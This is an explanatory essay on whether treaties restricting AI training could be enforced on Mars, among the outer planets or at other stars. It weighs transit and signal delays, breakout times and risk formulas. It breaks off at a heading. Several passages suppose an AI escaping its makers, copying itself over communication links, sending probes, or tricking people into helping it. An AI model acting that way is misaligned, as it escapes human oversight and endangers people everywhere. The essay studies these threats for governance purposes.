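# Enforcing limits on AI development within the solar system and between the stars

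## What enforcement requires and what distance does to it

An AI restraint regime is a set of rules limiting the development of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI), together with the means to check compliance and enforce the rules. No such regime yet binds the countries that lead in AI. Advocates mainly want to prevent, or at least postpone, artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task.

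Enforcing any limit on AI development requires someone to notice a violation and stop it in time. On Earth, an inspector can reach nearly any site within a day or so. With present-day spacecraft, reaching a settlement on Mars would take months, and reaching one around another star would take tens of thousands of years. How far from Earth enforcement could reach depends partly on distances and speeds, which astronomers know well. It also depends on how fast a hidden AI project could move and how well settlers could defend it, and there are only arguments and rough calculations about those.

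### Two proposals for restraint

Training shapes the behaviour of a modern AI system by adjusting billions or trillions of numerical settings whose meaning nobody can read directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that a superintelligence made this way would plausibly pursue goals of its own and drive humanity extinct. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent gave at least a one-in-ten chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from AI that outperforms people at all tasks. Opinion surveys are weak evidence about an unprecedented event, but the case for limits requires little more than a one-in-ten risk, since nuclear regulators already act on risks hundreds of times smaller.

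Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's preferred policy has two parts, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls the Off Switch and the Halt. The Off Switch is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. The Halt would use that capacity to enforce a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to build such systems safely. Barnett and Scher concede that the Halt would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits, and they rate its risk of locking in bad government as moderate.

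Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train an AI system. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for some near-frontier models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site before starting, and smaller runs would need no permission. To make it possible to count these operations, the treaty would require every chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth of AI chips in 2025) to be in a declared, monitored facility.

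The treaty would also restrict research. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. Ten years at that rate would cut it by a factor of nearly 60,000, and inspectors would then have to worry about ordinary computers.

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different plan in July 2026. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments intervene and delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* quotes the project's term for this agreement, a "verified slowdown".

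Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors may enter. They then together raise a shared limit on AI ability, and pause in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems spend years under guard working on how to make superintelligence safe.

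MIRI would halt AI development for as long as safety requires, whereas Plan A has something close to a deadline. Alexander's reasons for the near-deadline are relevant to enforcement anywhere. Treaties lapse, as New START, the last US–Russian nuclear arms treaty, did in 2026. Chips and algorithms improve, so a dangerous system may one day fit on hardware small enough to hide. Each side may also have hidden some chips from the start.

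### What both plans take for granted about Earth

Both plans depend on the same features of the present AI industry. Very few companies design AI chips, and only a few factories, such as those of TSMC in Taiwan, can make them. Advanced training needs thousands of chips in one place, which draw so much electricity that the buildings are hard to conceal. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one a tenth that size. To find smaller ones, the coalition would need sales records, interviews with technicians and police work. Enforcement also requires inspectors on site, and the draft treaty's example of adequate access is that they could reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

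Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and its calculation that a country training AI secretly on the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both figures come from modelling a situation that has never arisen. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the project's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Any plan that relies on counting chips also faces the objection that a sufficiently efficient new algorithm would make modest hardware dangerous. One reader raised this under the AI Futures Project's announcement, arguing that Plan A leaves researchers too free to find and publish such an algorithm. A reply pointed out that the plan includes substantial measures to slow algorithmic progress.

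Neither plan treats distance from Earth as an enforcement problem in its main provisions. The MIRI draft makes each country answerable for chip clusters "within their jurisdiction". Legally, that phrase might cover a satellite, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves a launched object under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it. But the draft's practical standard is measured in hours from an airport, and even the Moon exceeds it several times over. In *AI 2040*, space comes up after superintelligence arrives. The epilogue and a supplement on space governance concern who should own distant galaxies, apart from a passing suggestion about rules for probes that Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* takes up. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critic's response to that part of the scenario, objects to unequal property rights among the stars and does not discuss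 hidden data centres there.

The gap may matter sooner than settlements do, since companies are already considering data centres in orbit. Leicht's *Escape Velocity* describes the industry's hopes for 2031, when near-constant launches would each deploy dozens of satellites. That depends on launch prices. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* puts the present cost at roughly $1,500 per kilogram and finds that solar power in orbit would match the price of off-grid power on Earth if launch costs fell to about $250 per kilogram. Orbital data centres also appeal to companies because they would face fewer permitting delays. The Space Review (2026) notes that a bill before the US Congress would stop construction of new AI data centres, but that no nation may claim orbit as its territory. Still, low orbit is an easier case than anywhere farther out, because it is only a few hundred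 kilometres up and every satellite there passes within sight of tracking stations.

### Four things an enforcer does

"Enforcement" covers four activities, and distance affects them differently.

Detection means finding out that a violation is under way. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts the available methods by whose consent they require. A country can run satellites, intercept signals or recruit informers without anyone else's consent. Other methods work only if the suspected party admits inspectors, or if everyone has agreed to install special hardware in the chips.

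Inspection means examining a site from inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes the low-technology version for AI, in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none leave. Nuclear inspectors do much the same. States declare how much nuclear material they hold and where, and international inspectors measure it and compare the results with the declarations (*Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, 2023). An inspection can confirm a suspicion, and it can also clear an innocent party, which a telescope can rarely do.

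Interdiction means physically stopping a project by seizing, disabling or destroying it. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate only if those failed. They want chips gathered into known buildings partly because those are easier to disable. Plan A goes further. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each power would hold kill switches for the other's new computers, or the computers would be placed in third countries (American ones in Mongolia, Chinese ones in Canada) where a rival could destroy them without starting a world war.

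Deterrence means preventing a violation by credibly threatening to punish it afterwards. Scher and colleagues use the word differently in "deterrence-by-denial", where a government refrains because it expects somebody to shut the project down before it succeeds. That expectation is only as credible as the ability to stop the project in time. A threat of punishment can work even if the punisher arrives late, and this difference matters for distant settlements.

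### Response time against breakout time

Nuclear safeguards specialists use "breakout time" for the period a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb once it stopped complying. The AI equivalent is the time from the start of a violation to the point where the forbidden AI exists and can no longer be stopped. The enforcer's response time starts at the same moment and runs until effective action. An enforcer based on Earth succeeds only if

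$$T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{signal}} + T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{travel}} < T_{\text{breakout}}$$

Barnett and Scher apply the same test to countries that hold each other back by threatening sabotage. For the threat to work, a country must be able to detect a rival's project and sabotage it before the rival gains a decisive advantage.

The draft treaty's numbers show how quickly a violation could happen. One H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen of them, the largest cluster that could legally go unmonitored, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach the banned 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 of the same chips, running perfectly, would pass 10^24 in under three hours. Crossing that limit is a long way from having a superintelligence, and nobody knows how much computation that would take. But the calculation explains why the treaty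 puts inspectors inside large data centres before any training begins, since inspectors twelve hours' travel away would arrive after the limit had been passed.

An enforcer can therefore change either side of the inequality. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving the world's chips in existence may make breakout time too short. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Scarce hardware would lengthen breakout time beyond Earth too.

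### Distances, signals and journeys

Light lag is the time a signal takes to cover a distance at the speed of light, and nothing can shorten it. Transit time depends on the spacecraft. The transit times below, as far as Neptune, come from journeys that crews or robotic probes have made, except the lower figure for the asteroid belt, which is calculated for a fuel-efficient direct route. For the two most distant entries, transit time is the distance divided by the speed of Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft, which travels at about 17 kilometres a second. Voyager 1 is not heading for Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun.

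| Destination | Light lag, one way | Present-day transit time | Basis for the transit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 3 days | Apollo crews |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 7 to 9 months | Robotic orbiters and landers |
| Asteroid belt | 9 to 36 minutes | 15 months to 4 years | Economical direct route; Dawn probe to Vesta |
| Jupiter | 33 to 54 minutes | 13 months to 6 years | New Horizons flying past; Galileo entering orbit |
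| Neptune | About 4 hours | 12 years | Voyager 2, flying past |
| Oort cloud | About 12 days to 19 months | Roughly 550 to 28,000 years | Voyager 1's speed |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | About 75,000 years | Voyager 1's speed |

The ranges for the planets and the belt reflect their changing distance from Earth. The Oort cloud, the reservoir of comets between the planets and the nearest stars, has a wide range because astronomers have never observed it directly and infer its extent from the paths of comets. Its inner edge may be 2,000 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, and its outer edge 100,000 times as far.

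Travel takes far longer than signalling at every distance in the table. Voyager 1 moves at less than 1/17,000 of the speed of light, so signal delay adds little to the response time of an enforcer who must physically arrive. Suppose that observers on Earth needed a month to detect a forbidden project on Mars, that governments needed a week to decide, and that a ship then flew for eight months. The response would take a little over nine months, of which the signal would account for at most 22 minutes. Instant detection and decisions would save five weeks. Only a faster ship, or one already on its way, would save much more. The eight months also exclude any wait for a favourable launch date.

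Whether nine months is quick enough depends on how long the project takes. If settlers first had to build their own chip industry, and this took a decade, as Scher and colleagues estimate it would to rebuild one on Earth, ships from Earth could reach Mars or Jupiter in time, but not Neptune. Voyager 2 took twelve years to reach Neptune, and it did not have to slow down. If the settlers already had the chips and needed three months, enforcement from Earth would work no farther away than the Moon.

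Light lag matters more when the means of enforcement are already at the site but need permission from Earth. A report must reach Earth and an order must travel back, so signalling would delay a kill switch on Mars by 6 to 44 minutes, one near Neptune by more than eight hours, and one at Proxima Centauri by eight and a half years. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* recalls that authority once moved at the pace of a messenger on foot. Rulers coped with that delay largely by letting people on the spot decide.

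### Two ways around the condition

Resident enforcement places inspectors, sensors or forces at the settlement before anything has gone wrong, so no response has to travel from Earth. The draft treaty takes this approach on a small scale, with inspectors approving each large training run in person. The difficulty is then trust and access rather than speed. A settlement must admit the inspectors or be unable to refuse them, and the regime must keep trusting people whose superiors are months or years away.

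Deterrence avoids the condition in a different way, because the punishment may come long after the offence. Nuclear powers have relied on it for decades. One reason to doubt that it carries over to AI, given by Scher and colleagues, is that a single successful violation anywhere could be fatal for everyone. They credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs. A comparable record with superintelligence would be a failure. A punisher would also have to defeat someone who by then had the forbidden AI, or the AI itself. An AI that had escaped its makers might not care whether they were punished.

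People disagree about how far from Earth limits on AI could be enforced. Some think a regime could police the solar system but nothing outside it, and conclude that nobody should settle beyond it. Others expect enforcement to fail even within the solar system, once settlements can build AI or weapons faster than Earth can respond. Still others doubt that distance alone rules out enforcement, since a reliable enforcer might travel aboard every ship that leaves.

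## The view that the solar system is the largest enforceable area

One view is that a single authority could enforce rules throughout the solar system but not beyond it. In November 2022 a writer on an online forum asked how a civilisation might stay united after spreading to other stars. The writer thought that policing may be viable for a planetary "or even interplanetary" civilisation, but not for an interstellar one whose parts could not coordinate over such distances. The example was a ban on simulating conscious beings in order to torture them, though the writer did not endorse a police state to enforce it. A ban on superintelligence raises a similar problem, because breaking either ban requires little more than computers and the power to run them.

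The writer gave no reason for drawing the line at the edge of the solar system. The best reason is the size of the gap between the planets and the stars. A radio signal takes about 9,000 times as long to reach Proxima Centauri as to reach Neptune, the farthest planet. Officials on Earth could get an answer from settlers near Neptune within a working day, so they could negotiate, read inspectors' reports and hear appeals while a dispute was still going on. One exchange with Proxima Centauri would take most of a decade. At present-day speeds, the journey there would also take about 6,000 times as long as the journey to Neptune. Only the Oort cloud lies in between, but its outer parts are more than a year away by radio, which makes the edge of the solar system a vague boundary.

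The same writer looked for substitutes for conversation between a parent society and its colonies. The parent society could send software copies of its leaders with a colony ship, or give the colonists simulations of those leaders to consult. Either method works only while the copies and the originals keep thinking alike. Rulers would have to freeze their values permanently, or settlements would have to stay close enough to compare values and correct differences. The writer thought that stars within one galaxy might manage this comparison, perhaps once every million years. Comparisons that rare might keep two cultures recognisably related, but they could not stop an AI project that takes months.

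### Why more settled stars could mean more danger

JordanStone (2025), a doctoral student, makes the fullest argument for staying inside the solar system, at least for now, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. He begins by listing ten threats that he thinks could destroy a civilisation of any size, unlike an asteroid, which can ruin one planet while settlements elsewhere survive. One is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and tear apart all matter in its path. Another is self-replicating machines, since one malicious probe could copy itself from star to star. A third is a hostile superintelligence, which might use any of the other threats as a weapon.

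JordanStone estimated the chance that each threat is possible, and the chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if somebody set it off. He gave self-replicating machines 100 and 75 per cent, and superintelligence 100 and 80 per cent. He calls these figures guesses and offers no calculation for them. If they were right, and independent of each other, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the two could end a galactic civilisation. In a sequel he was less sure, and put his confidence that any such threat is real and powerful enough at between 20 and 70 per cent, depending on the day. The 80 per cent for superintelligence also relies on his earlier belief that the most advanced weapons would always beat the most advanced defences. Several readers rejected that belief, and he now leans the other way himself.

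He then argues that every independent star system adds another chance of disaster. Spreading out protects people against local catastrophes, because the survivors can rebuild, but it also multiplies the number of societies that could start a catastrophe that would not stay local, by accident or on purpose. Long delays between stars would make it hard for anyone else to govern these societies. He thinks the most likely motive would be a wish to end terrible suffering somewhere in the galaxy by ending everything. His argument requires only that each system have a chance above zero of starting such a catastrophe, whatever the reason, and he concludes that over a long enough time the total chance comes close to certainty.

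The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to JordanStone, calculated that a civilisation spread across 100 billion star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of such risk every century. To keep the total to 1 per cent per century, each system would have to keep its own risk to about one in ten trillion per century.

Ord also gave a model with invented numbers. Suppose that each planet has a 10 per cent chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone, and that survivors can always resettle a ruined planet. The risk of extinction each century is then about 10 per cent with one planet and about 1 per cent with two. It is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million. After that each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk reaches 63 per cent. The best number of planets changes little with Ord's inputs.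 If the chance of destroying everyone were a thousand times smaller, the best number would be nine. The solar system has room for six or nine settled worlds, which weakens the case for settling other stars as insurance against extinction.

### The ban and its six conditions

JordanStone concludes that governments should ban interstellar travel until people understand these threats and know how to govern a galaxy. He sets six conditions for the governing system:

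1. It must spread ahead of the settlers, or at least along with them.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It can identify every possible route to a galaxy-wide disaster, or to suffering on an astronomical scale.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing either.
6. It can recognise emerging alien civilisations, and then absorb them or cooperate with them so that the other conditions still hold.

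He remarks that a system which foresaw every danger, watched every preparation and could stop every attempt would more or less be God. He suspects that people would have to build a superintelligence to get such a system, and he admits that the scheme sounds authoritarian.

This creates a difficulty, which he does not discuss, for an AI restraint regime meant to prevent superintelligence. Such a regime could not build the governor that would make settling the stars acceptable, so its ban on departures would have to last at least as long as its ban on superintelligence, which might be decades under MIRI's Halt. The delay might do little harm at first. JordanStone cites a median forecast of 2248 for the first interstellar mission, from the prediction site Metaculus, and he expects that faster ships could overtake an early, slow one.

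### The arithmetic of many actors

A short formula captures the claim that the total risk approaches certainty. Let *p* be the chance that one actor causes a galaxy-wide disaster in a given year, *N* the number of actors and *t* the number of years. One actor gets through one year safely with probability 1 − *p*. If all the actors and all the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

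$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^{N \times t}$$

If *p* is 1 in 10,000 a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, and *t* is 1,000 years, a single actor has a 9.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one actor causes a disaster is about 63 per cent with ten actors and above 99.9 per cent with a hundred. Actors and years count equally in the formula, so ten actors over a thousand years carry the same risk as one actor over ten thousand.

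The result assumes that the yearly risk stays constant and that the actors fail independently, but either assumption may be false. The table gives the chance of disaster within 1,000 years when each assumption changes.

| Assumption | 1 actor | 10 actors | 100 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk, independent actors | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Each actor's risk halves every century | 2% | 18% | 86% |
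| Even odds that the disaster is impossible; if possible, double the risk | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| All actors behave as one | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

If each actor's risk halved every century, the yearly risks would add up to a finite total. A single actor would have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster however long it lasted, so time alone would no longer make disaster certain. More generally, Ord states that indefinite survival requires people to cut the risk by some constant fraction every century, which he thinks might take a deliberate and permanent effort. Doubling the number of actors every century would exactly offset halving the risk of each, but the doubling could not continue for ever. Ships slower than light can reach a number of stars that grows at most with the cube of the time elapsed, and a risk that kept halving would eventually fall faster than the number of reachable stars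 grew.

Risk could also rise. For superintelligence this is the more natural expectation, because better algorithms steadily reduce the hardware that a violator needs.

The table's third case comes from a reader's objection to JordanStone. Somebody who keeps tossing heads may have a two-headed coin, and every further head makes that more likely. Similarly, if a disaster is physically impossible, no number of actors or years will bring it about, so the total chance of the disaster can never exceed the chance that it is possible. This objection is strongest for vacuum decay, which JordanStone gave a 50 per cent chance of being possible, and weaker for superintelligence, which he and most of his critics think is possible. For AI, the open question is whether a superintelligence around one star could destroy people around all the others.

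Actors may also resemble one another. Settlements that kept the same laws, or let copies of the same software govern them, would tend to make the same choices, and in the extreme case a hundred of them would carry no more risk than one. They would also share any flaw, so if one made a mistake, the others would probably make it too.

The formula leaves out some protection given by the speed of light. A disaster on the far side of the galaxy would take tens of thousands of years to reach the solar system. This delay would matter for a civilisation of 100 billion stars, but hardly at all for one of a hundred, because the hundred star systems nearest the Sun all lie within about 25 light-years of it.

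### Independent actors among the planets

In the formula, *N* is the number of independent actors, regardless of the distance between them. An actor is independent if nobody else can stop it in time. Ord suspects that doubling the population of a well-governed star system would not double its risk, but that doubling the number of separately governed systems might. By the same reasoning, a settlement on Mars that Earth could not overrule would count as much as one at Proxima Centauri, and ten such settlements among the planets would give the same 63 per cent as ten stars. The number of planets does not limit the number of settlements, since astronomers have catalogued more than a million asteroids and settlers could also live in artificial habitats. In reply to a reader, JordanStone accepted that his argument might also apply to settling the solar system.

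Defenders of the solar-system view therefore have to show not only that stars are far apart but also that one authority could police the planets well enough to keep either the number of independent actors or the risk from each very low. Enforcement lowers *p*. If the authority stopped nine out of ten violations that would otherwise have succeeded, *p* in the example would fall to 1 in 100,000, and the chance of disaster over a thousand years would fall to 9.5 per cent with ten settlements and 63 per cent with a hundred. To keep the total risk from a hundred settlements below 1 per cent over a thousand years, the authority would have to hold each one's risk to about one in ten million a year. Ships take months to reach Mars and years to reach Neptune, so whether it could do this depends on how quickly a forbidden project could finish.

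Defenders also have to show that the authority could stop people from leaving. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that a civilisation might forbid departures simply to preserve its unity, but that motive would not ensure that the ban worked. The ban would have to stop every ship for as long as it lasted, because a single colony that escaped could found others, and each would add to *N* and be beyond anyone's control. It would also depend on effective policing within the solar system. An authority that could not inspect a settlement near Neptune would have trouble finding out whether the people there were training a forbidden AI or preparing a starship.

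## The view that enforcement already fails among the planets

Some scholars doubt that one authority could keep order even among the planets. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, of Johns Hopkins University, argues this at greatest length in *Dark Skies* (2020), a book mainly about war and government. Deudney objects to colonies on other planets, mines on asteroids and very large structures in space, and would put them off for at least several centuries. He does want more space science and more satellites to monitor arms-control treaties, according to the planetary scientist Ian Crawford's summary of the book in *Brightening the Skies* (2022).

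### Rival worlds

*Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney* notes that Deudney's argument is mostly about Mars and space stations, which lie inside the region the solar-system view treats as governable. Deudney expects settlements to become rivals of Earth and of one another, and to have terrible weapons. Anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from Earth may one day be able to steer one into it. He also thinks giant lasers might strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. He compares the result to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs".

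Deudney thinks people can live with dangerous weapons if their political institutions grow strong enough to restrain them. According to *Dark Skies* (2023), Bayesian Investor's review of his book, he relies on arms control and closer political unity. Settling space would make unity harder to reach because colonies would talk and mix with each other less, and their cultures would drift apart. Some people want colonies so that they can try new political systems. Deudney sees little hope that humanity will overcome its divisions in space if it cannot do so on Earth, where conditions favour cooperation.

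One of the dangers on Deudney's list is "restraint reversal". As The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, a reply from a supporter of settlement, explains it, military pressure from settlements near Earth could lead governments to loosen their treaties on nuclear weapons, and could make it harder to restrain other dangerous technologies, such as superintelligence. A government that feared an armed settlement would want the best military AI for itself, so a settlement could weaken Earth's limits on AI without training any AI.

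The reply objects that Deudney never puts numbers on the threats he describes or compares them with the dangers of staying on one planet. It also argues that asteroids make poor weapons. An attacker may have to wait centuries for one to pass near the target, and any sensible asteroid-tracking programme would detect the change of course. Nuclear warheads are smaller and easier to hide and aim. The argument about weapons weakens Deudney's case about asteroids more than his case about rivalry, since settlers could have nuclear warheads too.

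### Police who arrive too late

The philosopher Phil Torres (now Émile Torres), who drew on Deudney's work before the book appeared, published "Space colonization and suffering risks" (*Futures*, 2018). Torres starts from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that people without a common ruler fall into endless violence. As John Danaher reconstructs the argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), keeping the peace in space would require a common authority, but nobody could build one that worked, so settlers could never rule out a catastrophic war. Torres concludes that the longer humanity delays colonisation, the better.

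In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), an essay for a general audience, Torres asks whether the authorities could respond soon enough to make a difference. If the police came three weeks after a robbery, people would be no better off than with no police. Without an authority to keep the peace, neighbours who only want to defend themselves arm against each other, and each sees the other's weapons as preparation for an attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and Torres doubts that deterrence would solve it. Among billions of armed species, a victim might not know whom to punish, and weapons might become so powerful that the victim could not strike back. Each side would then have a reason to attack first.

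Most of this argument concerns the stars. Torres's examples are planets 10 to 20 light-years away, and a ship moving at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach the farthest. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018), the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Torres treats different scales as one. He calls delays of minutes and hours inside the solar system "rather trivial" and likens delays of years or decades to those in ancient empires. He thinks it naive to expect a colony on Mars to produce a new species and a deadly war.

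Ćirković is right that radio delays alone would not stop officials on Earth from governing Mars. Deterrence should also work better among a few dozen settlements than among billions of species, because a victim would have fewer suspects. But his comparison is about messages, while Torres's robbery example is about police who must travel to the scene. If a three-week wait makes police useless, police who needed months to reach Mars would already be useless there.

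Danaher objects that isolation should make war less likely. Hobbes's cycle begins when people compete for the same goods and fear their neighbours, and Danaher asks why anyone would care what people 200 light-years away are doing. This is a good reply to a prediction of war, but it does less to address worries about forbidden technology, since settlers whom everyone leaves alone can build what they like.

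Crawford accepts that an ungoverned rush into space would be dangerous, but he points out that humanity already lives with nuclear weapons and poorly regulated AI and without a common government. He argues that people will need stronger institutions whether or not they leave Earth, and that if they can build them here they can extend them into space, ideally as a federation. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, doubts that workable rules will come in time, citing the near-total lack of recent progress on governing space. Crawford's argument is also incomplete for AI, because proposals for restraint on Earth depend on nearby airports and a handful of chip factories as well as on institutions. A federation that extended its laws to Mars would still have to enforce them at a great distance.

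### The AI version

Neither Deudney nor Torres makes the argument that matters most for an AI restraint regime, and it needs fewer assumptions than theirs. Suppose that settlers on Mars begin a forbidden project that takes six months. Earth could learn of it on the first day, send a ship on the second and still arrive after the project was finished. The argument needs only one settlement, and its settlers need not hate anyone or have drifted far from Earth's culture. They may only want better medicine or cheaper labour, and laboratories on Earth already race one another to build more capable systems.

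Violating the draft treaty might take little hardware. The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and about 48 H100 chips, worth roughly $1.5 million in 2025, could in theory perform that many operations during an eight-month flight. Such a run would break the rule, but building something that nobody can stop might take much longer.

The argument rests on four premises. Each takes away one of the means by which Earth might stop a project.

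| Premise | What Earth loses if it is true | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| A project can finish within the transit time | Ships sent after a discovery | Slow projects, or forces already nearby |
| Settlers can hide the project or disguise it as permitted work | Early warning, and much of the value of resident inspectors | Waste heat, power use or informers that reveal it |
| The settlement can defend itself or threaten Earth in return | Raids, and credible threats of punishment | Habitats too fragile to risk a fight |
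| The settlement no longer needs Earth's chips | An embargo | Chip-making that stays on Earth |

A settlement could escape control in two ways. It could work quickly and in secret, in which case it would not need to win a fight, provided that its leaders did not fear punishment afterwards. Or it could defy Earth openly, which would require strong defences but neither speed nor secrecy. Both ways require chips, so Earth could keep control for as long as it could withhold them, whether or not the other premises are true. However, a settlement would keep any chips delivered before an embargo began.

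A colony's age may matter as much as its distance from Earth. A young colony on Mars would depend on Earth for chips, spare parts and perhaps food, so officials could punish it by cancelling a shipment. After a century the same colony might have its own factories, and its chip industry could also make weapons and provide plausible cover for a large computer. This view's premises would then tend to become true together. Enforcement might reach far from Earth while settlements were weak, and less far as they matured. The Moon would probably stay within reach longest.

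Ćirković argues that defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage over invaders from another star, who would face long delays and enormous supply problems. He offers this as a reason not to fear interstellar war, but the same advantage would protect a rogue project from enforcement. If attackers had the advantage instead, Earth could destroy a forbidden data centre on Mars, but settlers on Mars might be able to do similar damage to Earth. An article in The Space Review describes orbital habitats as fragile, which fits the second case better, and predicts that this fragility will make settlers cautious.

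### Whether distance also protects Earth

If Earth cannot reach a settlement quickly, a danger in the settlement may not be able to reach Earth quickly either. The Space Review calls the vacuum between settlements a barrier that even an advanced superintelligence might struggle to cross.

The astronomer Michael Garrett bases a proposal on this hope in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (2024). He mainly tries to explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, and suggests that superintelligence may destroy most civilisations before they settle a second planet. If people lived on several planets and AI ruined one, those elsewhere might survive and learn from the disaster. Researchers could also use different planets as "test beds" to study advanced AI without putting everyone at risk at once.

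Garrett himself sees a timing problem, because he thinks superintelligence could come within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining society on several planets may take many decades or centuries. Unless governments held AI back for that long, the dangerous experiments would take place on Earth before any remote laboratory existed. He doubts that governments can do this, and writes in The Conversation that rogue organisations would be hard to control even if every country accepted strict rules.

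A more basic difficulty is that software travels as a signal. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord argued that a hostile superintelligence, unlike war or disease, would probably strike every planet if it struck one. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes up this point while criticising the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that settling space would not reduce the risk of extinction enough to make a very long human future likely. The essay grants that misaligned AI could spread at the speed of light, but replies that a transmission needs someone to receive it. Among ten settlements, it argues, some would probably cut off contact for religious or moral reasons, or to survive. A reader answered that a hostile AI could send killer probes, which need no receiver, and that a present-day spacecraft takes only about ten years to reach Pluto. The writer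 thought that defenders might see such probes coming and that an AI would need strange motives to send them. The reader replied that an AI might want the raw materials.

Even if the writer is right, isolation protects the settlement that chooses it, while an authority on Earth has to keep listening if it wants reports from its inspectors. Researchers who run tests on Mars have to send home their results, and the same channel could carry a copy of the AI or messages designed to trick people into helping it. A system with a trillion numerical settings at two bytes each would fill two terabytes. In 2024 a NASA laser link to the Psyche probe reached 25 megabits a second from about one and a half times the distance between Earth and the Sun. At that rate the file would take about a week to send, while a ship carrying police the other way would take months.

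Earth would still have defences. Software needs computers, so a regime that kept large clusters in licensed buildings would leave an arriving AI few places to run. The Space Review suggests that a remote laboratory could be destroyed if an experiment went badly wrong, which might work if somebody had put the weapon there in advance and could use it without asking Earth. Distance would also make mistakes more likely. A settlement that refused all contact for fear of a hostile AI would also be refusing inspectors, and from Earth it would look much like a settlement that was building such an AI. The essay suggests that some isolated settlements might rely on their own superintelligences to keep others out, which the regime would exist to prevent.

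### Settlers and machines

Parts of this case, including new species, cultural drift, a desire for independence and the security dilemma in its usual form, depend on people living off Earth. People also make a site harder to attack, since a government would hesitate to bomb a town to destroy a data centre inside it.

The problems of transit time, concealment and light-speed transmission apply equally to an uncrewed data centre on an asteroid, which may well come before crewed settlements. Deudney remarks in Lit Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space* that keeping a person alive in space costs about what it did fifty years ago, while probes have kept getting cheaper. An embargo on food or air would not affect machines, although they would need spare parts and chips.

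An uncrewed site is easier to police while people on Earth own and operate it, because police can arrest them and a threat to destroy the site is more believable when doing so would kill nobody. That advantage would disappear if the owners lived beyond Earth's reach or if an AI system ran the site for itself. An AI that did not care about punishment could be stopped only by force or by cutting off its supplies, and a ship from Earth would take months to arrive whether or not anyone lived there.

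## The view that distance need not end enforcement

Police from Earth might arrive too late almost everywhere beyond the Moon, but some writers think this need not matter much. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies how the world might handle superintelligence, proposes sending an enforcer with the settlers, so that nobody has to come from Earth later. A commenter on an online forum argued that whoever first builds a trustworthy superintelligence could use it to gather so many resources in space that no later rogue AI could compete, which would make a ban largely unnecessary. Both arguments assume a superintelligence that does what people want, which nobody yet knows how to build.

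### An enforcer aboard every ship

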